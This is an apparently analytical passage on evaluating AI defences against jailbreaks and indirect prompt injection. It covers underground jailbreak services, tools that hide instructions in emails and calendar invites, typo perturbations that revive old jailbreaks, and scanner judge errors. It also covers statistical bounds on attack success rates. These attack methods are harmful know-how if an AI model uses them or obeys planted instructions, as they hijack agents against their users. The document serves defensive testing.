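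Other sellers hide the jailbreak inside a product. Claremont Graduate University (2025) warns that many chatbots advertised as criminal models are only web pages that add a jailbreak to the customer's request and pass it to a commercial OpenAI model. *Malla (2024)*, an academic study of nine underground marketplaces and forums, found 14 such services, built either on commercial models or on models without restrictions. The customer needs no skill and may never see the jailbreak. But if the model's provider blocks that jailbreak, the service stops working for every customer until the seller finds another.

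Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum threads where criminals exchange jailbreak templates, resell access to commercial models and advertise for prompt engineers. It also quotes some who are skeptical of AI. Sophos did not verify what sellers claimed their tools could do.

The newest products on sale are for attacking other people's agents. In *Notes from Underground*, the email security company Proofpoint reports advertisements for programs that produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions, at prices from about $150 a month. The emails hide the instructions as white text on a white background. Some calendars add an invitation before its recipient accepts it, so an assistant may read the planted instructions when it summarizes the day. These tools would make indirect prompt injection a low-skill attack, because anyone who can pay could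 use them.

Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text in one of the PDF files, because of where the seller had put it. It has not seen criminals use hidden email instructions regularly or at scale, and suggests that they have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. Google's scan of public web pages, described earlier, also found little use of the working attacks that researchers had published. Later stories in the trade press, including *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026), rely on Proofpoint's July report and so do not confirm it independently.

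### When a good score shows only memory

A model trained on a public jailbreak collection will probably score well on it. The model may have learned to resist the techniques in the collection or only to recognize the wording, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Outsiders can seldom check whether a model was trained on the collection, because commercial developers rarely publish their training data.

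The safeguards OpenAI added to the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 seem to have reacted to the wording of jailbreak templates and not to the requests inside them. When Shen and colleagues put a harmless question, the sum of one and one, into jailbreaks that no longer worked, the model still refused to answer. Adding random typing errors to 5% of the words in the templates raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%, and errors in 10% of the words raised the best prompt's rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Making such changes takes no expertise. Any tester can also repeat the check with the harmless question, which costs almost nothing.

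Young found a similar gap in filters. He tested ten publicly available filter models on 1,300 prompts from public sets and 145 newly written ones. The filter with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that filters may have been trained on the public sets but says he cannot prove it.

One problem with Young's comparison is that about 500 of the public prompts were ordinary harmless conversations, which most of the filters correctly let through. If these are removed using his own totals, Qwen3Guard's drop is as large as before, from roughly 91% to 30%. But Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, with a reported drop of 26 points, caught only about 22% of the public attacks and 19% of the new ones, so memory has little to do with its poor results.

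Young's new prompts are also disguised as business or research questions, while the public benchmark requests are often openly harmful. A filter could reasonably allow one of his examples, a question about what security measures protect against social engineering. Some of Qwen3Guard's drop may therefore reflect harder or more debatable prompts.

*GuardNet (2026)* reports a more extreme result that calls for the same caution. A widely used filter, protectai-v2, scored perfectly on a test set that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 examples from JailbreakBench. The researchers conclude that the filter had memorized its training data. But most of JailbreakBench's harmful requests are stated plainly, and a filter designed to detect attempts to manipulate a model may not flag them. A fairer test would use new prompts with the same techniques as those in the first test set.

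### Why developers should still block known attacks

A filter that recognizes only published templates is still useful, because it will stop everyone who pastes one in unchanged. The 2023 prompts that remain on the forums suggest that some people do this.

A filter can also recognize more than exact copies. Piet and colleagues trained one on jailbreaks from a single month of 2023 and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. When they retrained a filter every week using its own labels instead of new human ones, it missed 0.3% and wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. They sampled many of the test jailbreaks in proportion to JailbreakChat votes, which favors popular templates, and assumed that attackers were not trying to get around the filter. The results therefore measure protection against copying, and the researchers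 acknowledge that self-training fails against completely new attacks.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers concentrate on blocking new jailbreaks quickly, since nobody has built a model that resists them all. The researchers took one successful example of each of six attack strategies, had a language model write up to a thousand similar prompts per strategy, and trained a filter on them. Attacks of the same kind then succeeded 99.6% less often than before, and altered versions 93.6% less often. In one altered version, the attacker wrote the request in Morse code instead of a simpler cipher. So a filter trained on known attacks can learn something about the technique as well as the wording.

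Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions themselves, and a determined attacker might find better ones. Their method also depends on the developer noticing a successful jailbreak soon after someone uses it, which is easier when the template is on a public forum than when a few people keep it private. Within those limits, a developer has good reason to train on every public collection, but then needs different prompts to test the result.

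## How a scanner attacks a system and judges the result

A tester with a collection of jailbreaks usually uses a scanner to send them to the system. A full run can produce tens of thousands of responses, too many to read, so a program or a language model has to decide which attacks succeeded. Its mistakes affect the reported success rate, and researchers at Fujitsu have twice found that these mistakes can be large.

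### One run with fixed attacks

The free scanner garak is a clear example of the steps because many of its attacks are static. Nvidia owns the project, and the newest release listed in *Garak Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, is version 0.17.0 from September 2026.

The tester first chooses a target. Derczynski and colleagues designed garak to attack anything that accepts and returns text. The target can be a model on the tester's own computer, a commercial model reached with an access key, or a finished product with a web address. For the mail assistant, the tester would write a short file that specifies how to send the assistant a message and where to find its reply.

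Next, the tester chooses the attacks. Garak groups its prompts into probes, each of which tests for one kind of failure. One sends versions of "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a well-known role-play jailbreak. Others hide a request in an encoding, ask for malware, or check whether the model recommends nonexistent software packages. A criminal could publish malware under the invented names. Running every probe can take hours.

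Garak can also alter the prompts before sending them, by putting them in lower case, paraphrasing them, encoding them, or translating them into another language and back. Shen and colleagues made this kind of change when they added typing errors to old jailbreaks.

By default, garak collects ten responses to each prompt. Detectors then judge the responses. The detector for "Do Anything Now" looks for words such as "DAN" or "Developer Mode". The one for invented packages looks up each recommended package in an online index. Other detectors are machine-learning models that recognize, for example, toxic language.

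For each probe and detector, garak prints how many responses passed out of the total, such as 840 out of 840. It also saves every prompt, response and verdict in a file, so anyone who doubts the verdicts can judge the responses again without repeating the attack. Garak's summary page can sort the results by several published lists of AI risks, and Derczynski and colleagues warn that the choice of list changes the headline results.

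Garak's *FAQ* says that its results do not have scientific validity. A higher pass rate on a given probe is better than a lower one, but pass rates from different probes can't be compared. For example, a model that passes 90% of the encoding tests and 70% of the malware tests is not necessarily weaker against requests for malware.

Garak compares each pass rate with those of a set of reference models and reports a Z-score, the number of standard deviations the pass rate is above or below their average. If a detector makes similar mistakes on every model, the comparison partly cancels them out. But the developers prefer open-weight models for the reference set because these are easier to survey, so a commercial product with its own filters could get a good Z-score without being hard to attack.

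### Attacks that a model writes during the run

PyRIT, a free toolkit from Microsoft, can produce attacks that nobody has written in advance. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an attempt to obtain a program that secretly records keystrokes. The tester gives this goal to a language model, which writes a message to the target. Another model judges the target's response. If the judge decides the attack failed, the attacking model reads the response and tries again in the same conversation, until the judge reports success or the conversation reaches a set limit.

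The judge therefore affects the attack as well as the score. If the judge wrongly reports a success, the conversation ends and the tester never learns whether the next message would have worked. If it misses a success, the attacking model keeps changing an approach that has already worked.

PyRIT's judges can answer yes or no, give a grade from 1 to 5 or give a score between 0 and 1. With a grade or a score, the success rate also depends on where the tester sets the cutoff. PyRIT can use another model to check the judge's work, and users can rewrite the instructions for both the attacker and the judge. Brokman and colleagues found that using this flexibility takes considerable skill in writing prompts, so PyRIT is less suited to a low-skill attacker than a scanner with ready-made attacks. They tested version 0.2.2, and PyRIT has developed a good deal since then. On a course page in *attacking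 ai tooling*, kkmookhey lists version 0.13.0, from April 2026, and notes that PyRIT can send its attacks to any product with a suitable web interface, which would include many agents.

Giskard, from a French company of the same name, fits its attacks to the product. The tester describes what the product is for, and a language model turns this into a list of requirements. One requirement for a mail assistant might be that it never sends a message to anyone the user has not named. A model then writes prompts meant to make the product break the requirements, and a judge checks whether the responses break them. Giskard has since added attacks for agents. Its *Excessive Agency (OWASP LLM 06)* describes attempts to make an agent use functions or open documents that the user has no right to. Giskard's *Internal Information Exposure* describes attempts to extract the agent's system prompt and list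 of tools.

Version 0.15.0 of garak, released in May 2026, added a probe for attacking agents. The tester describes the agent's tools, or garak prompts the agent to list them. A language model then looks for a weakness in each tool and writes an attack. If the attack fails, the model reviews the earlier attempts and tries an improved version in a new conversation. By default, garak allows five attempts per tool and stops when one succeeds. The probe runs only if the tester selects it, so a company that reports running garak's standard scan on its agent may not have tested the tools this way.

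Garak's way of counting these attempts can also hide a serious result. Suppose the mail assistant has four tools, and the attack breaks one on the fifth attempt while the other three withstand all five. Garak combines the attempts for all the tools, so it would report one success in 20 attempts, or 5%, although an attacker could now misuse one tool in four. If the attack had worked on the first attempt, garak would have reported one success in 16, or about 6%.

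### What Fujitsu found in 2024

Brokman and colleagues tested the scanners garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval. CyberSecEval is Meta's scanner for models that write code. It includes jailbreaks, but much of it checks what happens when an ordinary programmer asks for help. In one test, it gives the model the ten lines of code that come before a known security flaw and checks whether the model completes the code with the same flaw. To judge the result, a program checks the code, without running it, against rules written by Meta's security experts.

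The researchers ran about 5,000 prompts against four models of the time: Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. Each scanner judged whether its own attacks had succeeded. The table gives the share of jailbreak attempts that each scanner reported as successful.

| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
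| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

The reported attack success rate for GPT-4o ranges from 8% to 55% across the scanners. The weakest model also differs by scanner. Command R has the highest rate on three of them and the second lowest on PyRIT. Much of this variation must come from the attacks, since each scanner uses different ones. Chouldechova and colleagues argued that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on comparisons like this, between unlike things.

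The scanners' judges also made errors. Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 responses by hand and compared the scanners' verdicts with those labels. PyRIT and Giskard, which rely mainly on language models as judges, were the most reliable on average. Garak had the largest margin of error, 26%, for a group of attacks that includes attempts to make a model accept false claims. The researchers write that this corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks.

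The 37% is the worst result for one group of attacks on one model, though people often repeat it as if it described garak as a whole. It is also unclear what the figure measures. The phrase "detecting successful attacks" suggests that the judge missed 37% of the real successes. Elsewhere, the researchers call it a rate of misclassification, which would also include false alarms, and they give no separate counts. Of the five errors they describe in detail, four are missed successes and one is a false alarm. They chose these to illustrate different causes, so the ratio is weak evidence of how common each type is.

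The labels may also make the judges look better than they were, because the researchers left out ambiguous responses, which are the hardest to judge. The versions they tested are now two years old, so the figures are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes judges make than of how any current scanner performs.

### Why judges get it wrong

The simplest judges search each response for a list of refusal phrases and count the attack as a success if none appear. They raise a false alarm when a model refuses in words that are not on the list, and they can miss a successful attack when a model uses a listed word while complying. In an example from Brokman and colleagues, a jailbroken model said it was willing to write "unethical" content. Giskard's rule treated the word as a sign of refusal and marked the response as safe.

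Rules that look for signs of success can fail on equally small details. One jailbreak told the model to begin its answers with a character's name and a colon. The model took on the character but left out the colon, so garak recorded the attack as a failure. This was a mistake given the attack's goal, which was to make the model play the character. But the rest of the response was harmless, so a tester who cares only about dangerous content might prefer garak's verdict.

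A judge can also count a failed attack as a success. A model may agree to help and then give only general advice or nonsense. A judge that looks for a marker such as "DAN", or only for the absence of a refusal, will count this as a success. Language models used as judges make a similar mistake. In a later Fujitsu study, one sometimes counted an attack as successful when the target had decoded only part of a hidden text, although the attack required all of it.

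Language models can also misread their instructions. In one of PyRIT's attacks, the target refused and then gave the harmful answer. The judge identified the harmful part but classified the response as safe because it contained a refusal. In one case using Giskard's method, the model that wrote the requirements included a requirement that the product offer users a way to report problems. When the product refused to explain how to break into a school's computers, the judge failed it for not mentioning a way to report problems.

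Judges can also disagree because they define success differently. The later study, *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), kept the attacks and responses fixed and changed only the judge. It ran 25 categories of attack from garak 0.13.2 against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5 mini, producing about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. Garak's own judges labelled each pair, and so did Grok 4.1, a language model given general instructions for recognizing a successful attack.

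The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. In the misleading claims category, they disagreed on 97%. Judges guessing at random would disagree only about half the time, so carelessness cannot explain this. The two were probably applying nearly opposite definitions of success.

This category may also explain some of the 2024 result. The group of attacks with the 26% margin contained 2,852 prompts, but Brokman and colleagues measured garak's errors on it by labelling 90 prompts from only two attack types, one of which was misleading claims. If garak's judge already had the same problem then, a fault in one detector could have made the whole group look unreliable.

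Erez and colleagues used a third judge, GPT-5.2, with more detailed instructions, to find out which of the two was right. In the 22 categories, garak's judges gave the same verdict as GPT-5.2 on 72% of the responses, and Grok did on 89%. The researchers call these figures accuracy, but the figures measure agreement with another language model. If Grok and GPT-5.2 make the same mistakes, 89% overstates Grok's accuracy. The only human check was by the first author, who labelled a sample of 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them.

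The gap between garak's judges and Grok varied widely by type of attack. On requests for malware, garak's judge agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 21% of responses, compared with 95% for Grok. On attempts to make a model repeat text from its training data, garak's judge agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok did, at 88% compared with 79%. A fixed rule has an advantage when success means producing an exact piece of text. Erez and colleagues got their best overall result, 89.9%, by using Grok for 17 categories and garak's judges for the other five.

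A majority vote of Grok, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4 agreed with GPT-5.2 on 88.1% of responses, slightly less than Grok, the best of the three, did alone. A panel, such as the five models that judged the attacks in Franco's HackAgent study, helps most when its members make different mistakes, and weaker judges can outvote a good one. Using a better judge is affordable. Replacing all of garak's judges with Grok added $5.25 to a scan that had cost less than $15.

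### Judging an agent by what it did

With agents, a judge can often check whether the forbidden action took place. Suppose a planted email tells the mail assistant to forward a contract to a stranger. If the assistant says it forwarded the contract, a judge that sees only this final reply may count a success, even if the tool returned an error and nothing was sent. Or the assistant may forward the contract but report only that it has finished going through the unread mail, in which case both the judge and the user miss the attack.

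According to garak's documentation, the judge for tool attacks receives the agent's reply, the name of the tool, the suspected weakness and the attack prompt. The documentation does not list a record of the agent's tool calls among these inputs. The judge also counts a partial success as a success if its confidence is high enough. By default, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b both writes the attacks and judges them, so it may be biased towards judging its own attacks successful. If the scanner stored a verdict during the attack, the detector reuses it instead of judging the response again.

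In the tests described in *Red Teaming an Agent*, by the security company Dreadnode, the tester supplies a program that runs the agent and returns its response and tool calls. Whether an attack succeeded depends on which tool ran and with what arguments. Dziemian and colleagues used two judges, a program and a language model. The split is sensible because a program can check whether a message left the outbox, but deciding whether a summary is misleading takes some interpretation.

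A check on actions still has to define the forbidden action correctly. If it flags every message to a new address, it will raise a false alarm when the user asked for that message. A rule that covers only the send tool will miss an assistant that leaks the contract by putting its text into a web address and opening the page. Multi-step attacks are even harder to define, because reading a file and sending an email may each be normal, and only the combination is harmful.

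Such checks also require access that many testers do not have. The vendor can read the log of tool calls, but a buyer who tests a finished product from outside may see only the replies. The buyer can still set up a test mailbox and a receiving address to see whether the contract arrives. This takes more effort per attack than reading text, which is one reason a low-effort scan of an agent often measures what the agent wrote.

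### Correcting the success rate

A tester who knows how often a judge errs can correct the success rate for those errors. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of successful attacks it marks as successes, and its specificity, which is the share of failed attacks it marks as failures. Garak now measures both for some of its detectors, using responses labelled partly by people and partly by language models. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* calls sensitivity "hit recall" and specificity "pass recall".

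The observed success rate has two parts, the real successes that the judge catches and the failures that it mistakes for successes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a scanner reports that 10% of attempts succeeded, and its judge has a sensitivity of 0.63 and a specificity of 0.98. The sensitivity is what Fujitsu's 37% would imply if that figure counted only missed successes, and the specificity is invented. The true success rate is then (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.63 − 0.02), or about 13%. In 1,000 attempts, about 131 attacks succeed. The judge labels about 83 of them as successes, along with about 17 of the 869 failures, for a reported total of 100.

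The corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity, because most attacks fail and misjudging even a small share of those failures produces many false alarms. With a specificity of 0.95 instead of 0.98, the same observed 10% would mean a true rate of about 9%, so the correction would lower the rate instead of raising it. If the scanner had reported only 2%, all of those successes could have been mistakes by a judge with a specificity of 0.98, and the corrected rate would be zero. The corrected rate can also be negative, which means that the assumed specificity is wrong, unless sampling error explains it.

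A judge's general quality score can mislead for the same reason. Garak ranks its detectors by F1, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of reported successes that are real). On a test set where half the attacks succeed, the judge in the example would have a precision of 97% and an F1 of 0.76, which garak classes as good. On a product where only 1% of attacks succeed, its precision would fall to 24%, so about three out of four reported successes would be false alarms.

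Rubinlake recommends reviewing the reported successes by hand, which is practical when there are few of them. This removes false alarms but doesn't find successes that the judge missed. To estimate how many it missed, someone also has to read a sample of the responses it marked as safe.

A judge can mislabel many responses and still report a nearly correct success rate, because false alarms and missed successes offset each other in the total. In the 200 responses that Erez and colleagues checked by hand, GPT-5.2 made ten false alarms and missed four successes. It mislabeled 7% of the responses but counted only six successes too many, so the success rate it reported was three percentage points too high. A company that wants to fix particular weaknesses, however, needs the individual labels to be correct.

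The correction works only if the judge errs as often on the new target as it did on the responses used to measure it. That is risky to assume, because much of a judge's error comes from how a model phrases things. Suppose a vendor measured the judge above on one model and then uses it on another that refuses more politely, in words the judge does not recognize as a refusal. The sensitivity stays at 0.63, but the specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.92. If the scanner again reports 10%, a correction based on the old figures still gives an estimate of 13%, while the true rate is about 4%.

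Fujitsu's two studies differ on how much a judge's errors vary between models. In the 2024 comparison, the margin of error for one group of garak's attacks was 26% on Command R and 13% on GPT-4o. In the other study, Erez and colleagues report that the uncertainty depended mainly on the type of attack and hardly at all on the model. But they describe calculating it from a single agreement rate for each type of attack. If that rate combined all three models, the uncertainty would look the same for each model even if the judge's errors varied between them.

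A judge's error rate clearly depends on the type of attack, even if it doesn't depend on the model. A vendor who measures that rate on one mixture of attacks and then runs a different mixture will apply the wrong correction. Correcting for each type separately is safer.

Repeated attempts also raise the false alarm rate when the vendor counts goals instead of attempts. If the judge's specificity is 0.98, five independent attempts at one goal have about a 10% chance of producing at least one false alarm, even on a tool that resists them all. The chance may be higher if the attacking model revises its prompts according to the judge's verdicts, because it can learn to elicit responses that fool the judge. The judge's specificity would then be lower than the figure measured on fixed prompts.

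The remedy is to label a new sample of responses by hand whenever the target, the attacks or the judge changes. The sample should come from the new run and include responses that the judge marked as failures. Garak already saves everything needed, but the labelling takes hours for each product and version, and people choose scanners largely to avoid that work.

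## What a low success rate against known attacks proves

If a scanner gets the mail assistant to forward a contract to a stranger, and a tester confirms that the contract arrived, that is enough to prove the assistant has a weakness. A single failed attack proves almost nothing, because a slightly different attack might have worked, and so might the same attack on another run. After many failures, the tester can calculate an upper limit on how often such attacks succeed, but the limit applies only to attacks from the same source as those in the test.

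### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen only failures can ask how high *p* could be before such a run of failures became unlikely. The usual threshold is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

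The test cannot rule out a success rate of 1%, though the true rate may be much lower or even zero. At 10,000 attempts a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 successes a day. A single attacker can come close to that volume of attempts. In the larger campaign that GreyNoise recorded, two addresses produced about 7,300 sessions a day. To lower the upper bound to one success per 10,000 attempts, and so to one a day at 10,000 attempts a day, the tester would need 30,000 attempts without a success.

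If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the upper bound would have risen only to about 1.6%. The success would still have mattered a great deal, because the company would have had a working attack to study and a flaw to fix.

A test with no successful attacks is weaker evidence if the vendor could choose which result to publish. If the true success rate is 1%, a vendor who runs the 300-attempt test 20 times has about a 63% chance of at least one run with no successes. A judge that misses one successful attack in three also weakens the result, raising the upper bound on the true rate from 1% to 1.5%.

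### Attempts that repeat one another

Attempts in a real test are rarely independent. Garak generates ten responses per prompt by default, so a score of 840 out of 840 may come from only 84 prompts. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate if all 840 responses are independent. If all ten responses to a prompt always turn out the same way, there are only 84 independent results, and the bound is about 3.6%.

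Most tests fall between these extremes. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts in each group and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten responses per prompt and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 840 responses count as about 153 independent ones, and the bound is about 2%.

Prompts with different wording can also be versions of the same attack. If all 1,405 jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.2% counting each prompt separately, but 2.3% counting each of the 131 families once.

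The same problem arises when a test makes many attempts in a few scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test in which Shade, an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, had 200 attempts in each scenario to plant instructions that a computer-operating agent would follow. It never succeeded when the model used extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting, and Anthropic calls the test fully saturated. The card does not give the number of scenarios, but every other rate it reports for 200 attempts is a multiple of one fourteenth, so there were probably 14. The upper bound is about 0.1% if we count the 2,800 attempts, but 19% if we count the 14 scenarios.

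The newer Claude Opus 5 underwent a larger test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If these scenarios are typical of what the agent will meet on the web, the result puts an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed.

Even a large number of independent attempts with one kind of attack provides little evidence about other kinds. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B on 420 simulated agent tasks. Without any added defence, the model resisted two well-known fixed attacks, IgnorePrev and InjecAgent, in all 840 attempts. From these results alone, a tester could have reported an upper bound of 0.4% on the attacks' success rate. But on the same tasks, ChatInject, another fixed attack, which imitates the formatting that marks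 who is speaking in a chat, succeeded 33% of the time.

### What an attacker gains by trying again

A low-skill attacker whose first attack fails can send another. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribes a chart of attack success rates for five models after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, taken from Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares these rates with the formula's predictions from the one-attempt rate.

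| Model | 1 try | 10 tries, predicted | 10 tries, measured | 100 tries, predicted | 100 tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 99% | 63.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 53% | 41.9% | over 99% | 72.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 58% | 51.1% | over 99% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | over 99% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | over 99% | 87.8% |

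Press accounts differ on which test produced these numbers. VentureBeat attributes the Opus 4.5 figures to Shade's attacks on coding agents, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark. The system card supports The Decoder. In it, Anthropic reports results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, but only for 1 and 200 attempts on the coding test, where the rates are much lower, at 0.3% and 10.0% with extended thinking. VentureBeat itself gives 4.7% as the benchmark result later in the same article.

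The benchmark's attacks come from a competition in which thousands of skilled people attacked AI agents. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models, so they are much stronger than an average prompt from a forum. But sending them takes no skill, and anyone with a copy of the collection could make a hundred attempts.

The card has one chart for indirect prompt injection and another that adds direct prompt injection and jailbreaks. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of the card, thezvi gives the 4.7% figure while discussing direct attacks, which suggests that it comes from the combined chart. If so, the 63% probably overstates the risk from planted text alone, because Anthropic found that adding the direct attacks raised success rates for every model.

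The formula predicts too many successes because it applies the same 4.7% chance to every scenario. If an agent is instead immune in 90 of 100 scenarios and fails 47% of the time in the other ten, the average for one attempt is still 4.7%. Ten attempts per scenario will succeed at least once in nearly all of the ten weak scenarios, but another 90 can't raise the success rate above 10% because the agent is immune in the rest.

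A less extreme mixture fits the Opus 4.5 figures closely. If attacks never succeed in 37 of 100 scenarios and succeed on 7.5% of tries in each of the other 63, the expected success rates after 1, 10 and 100 tries are 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%. Anthropic does not publish results for each scenario, so other mixtures are possible. Similarity among the attacks could also contribute to the gap, since an agent that resists one attack will tend to resist others like it.

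The 37 scenarios may not be immune, either. If attacks on each one worked once in 10,000 tries on average, the result after 100 tries each would be almost the same, but after 10,000 tries each, about 23 of them would have broken.

The gap between predicted and observed success is wider in the coding test. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 with standard thinking succeeded 0.7% of the time, from which the formula predicts a 75% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. Shade reached 17.5%, even though it learns from its failures and should therefore do better than independent attempts. The gap is smaller on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes success rates against Opus 5 of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15, where the formula predicts about 3%.

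thezvi warns that attempts can pile up until one eventually works. Against a single target, the benchmark suggests that this may take far more than a hundred tries. But an attacker who does not care which target falls can send one attack to each of many people. The expected number of successes then depends only on the average rate, however unevenly the risk is spread. If a planted email worked 4.7% of the time on average, 10,000 emails to 10,000 assistants would produce about 470 successes.

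### Thousands of attacks and few ideas

A vendor may say that it has trained or tested its agent on thousands of successful attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, questions how many of these were the same attack. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* gives an example from a competition with 1,433 winning attacks. A faked executive approval that got past an expense agent used the same approach as an attack that made a supply agent order 50 times too much.

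He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection of working attacks produces a better defence. They used two attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write planted instructions, rewarding it whenever the target agent does what the attacker wants. The targets, two small open-weight models (Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B), worked on 560 practice tasks, each combining a user's request with an attacker's goal.

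Against Qwen, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and found 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and found 4,282. Against Llama, RL-Hammer found nearly as many working attacks as PISmith, 1,671 compared with 1,783.

The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to take the same actions with the planted text present as it had without it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted the tasks and earned a reward only if it completed the user's request without carrying out the attacker's.

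The final test used 40 tasks from another benchmark, AgentDojo, and three attacks not used in training: ChatInject and two search methods that rewrite the planted text up to about 250 times per task. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of these attacks hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
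| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but this is weak evidence that size was the cause. On Llama, PISmith's collection was only 7% larger, so those two comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of size. On Qwen, it was two thirds larger, and it gave the weaker defence in one comparison and the stronger defence in the other. The only large gap was eight tasks, under reinforcement learning. If the two sets of 40 results were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten.

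The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. He and colleagues chose them because fixed attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, and they call the test a stress test. The 19 hijacked tasks therefore do not mean that attackers would succeed on nearly half of ordinary tasks. The results show that a tool can find many more working attacks without producing a better defence.

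The likely reason is repetition. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already found that it could satisfy its variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *PISmith* (2026) reports that more varied training data raised the tool's average first-try success against one defended model from 87% to 99%, but a higher success rate does not show that the tool found new techniques.

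He and colleagues checked for repetition by having a language model describe how each working attack redirected the agent. They then grouped the descriptions into strategies. Another model rated, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies in each collection explained the unseen ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped improving, and sometimes fell, after about the first fifth of training.

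These scores support the explanation but do not prove it. Adding attacks to a collection cannot remove the strategies already in it, so a falling score must partly reflect the method. The researchers suggest that common strategies may crowd out rare ones when the program groups the descriptions. They also acknowledge that nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement.

Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward when it succeeds in a way that its known strategies do not explain. It also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. On 420 AgentDojo tasks, five fixed attacks succeeded in an average of 0.4% to 2.2% of attempts against the four models trained this way.

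The researchers also ran the two search methods against three of these models on the 40 weak tasks. The searches hijacked 0% to 10% of the tasks, compared with 7.5% to 92.5% for the same models without PIPETTE. These rates cannot be compared directly with those for fixed attacks, because the searches had many tries at tasks already known to be weak. The researchers used a small model to write the attacks and note that a larger attack budget might achieve more.

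The best result, zero hijacked tasks on Llama with one of the searches, is also less conclusive than it looks. With 40 tasks, the upper bound on the hijack rate is about 7%, and the same search had hijacked only three of the 40 before the training.

### Good uses for known attacks

A company can use a fixed set of attacks to check whether an update has made its agent more vulnerable, because only the agent changes between tests. Franco's results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are hard to compare because he also changed the attacking model.

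The tester can then focus on the attacks whose results differ between versions. Suppose that 291 of 300 attacks have the same result on both versions of the mail assistant, eight that used to fail now succeed, and one that used to succeed now fails. If the update had made no difference, each of the nine changes would have been equally likely to go in either direction, and at least eight would have been for the worse only about 2% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that the update weakened the assistant, although the attacks' overall success rate rose by only 2.3 percentage points. The tester should still run the changed attacks several times.

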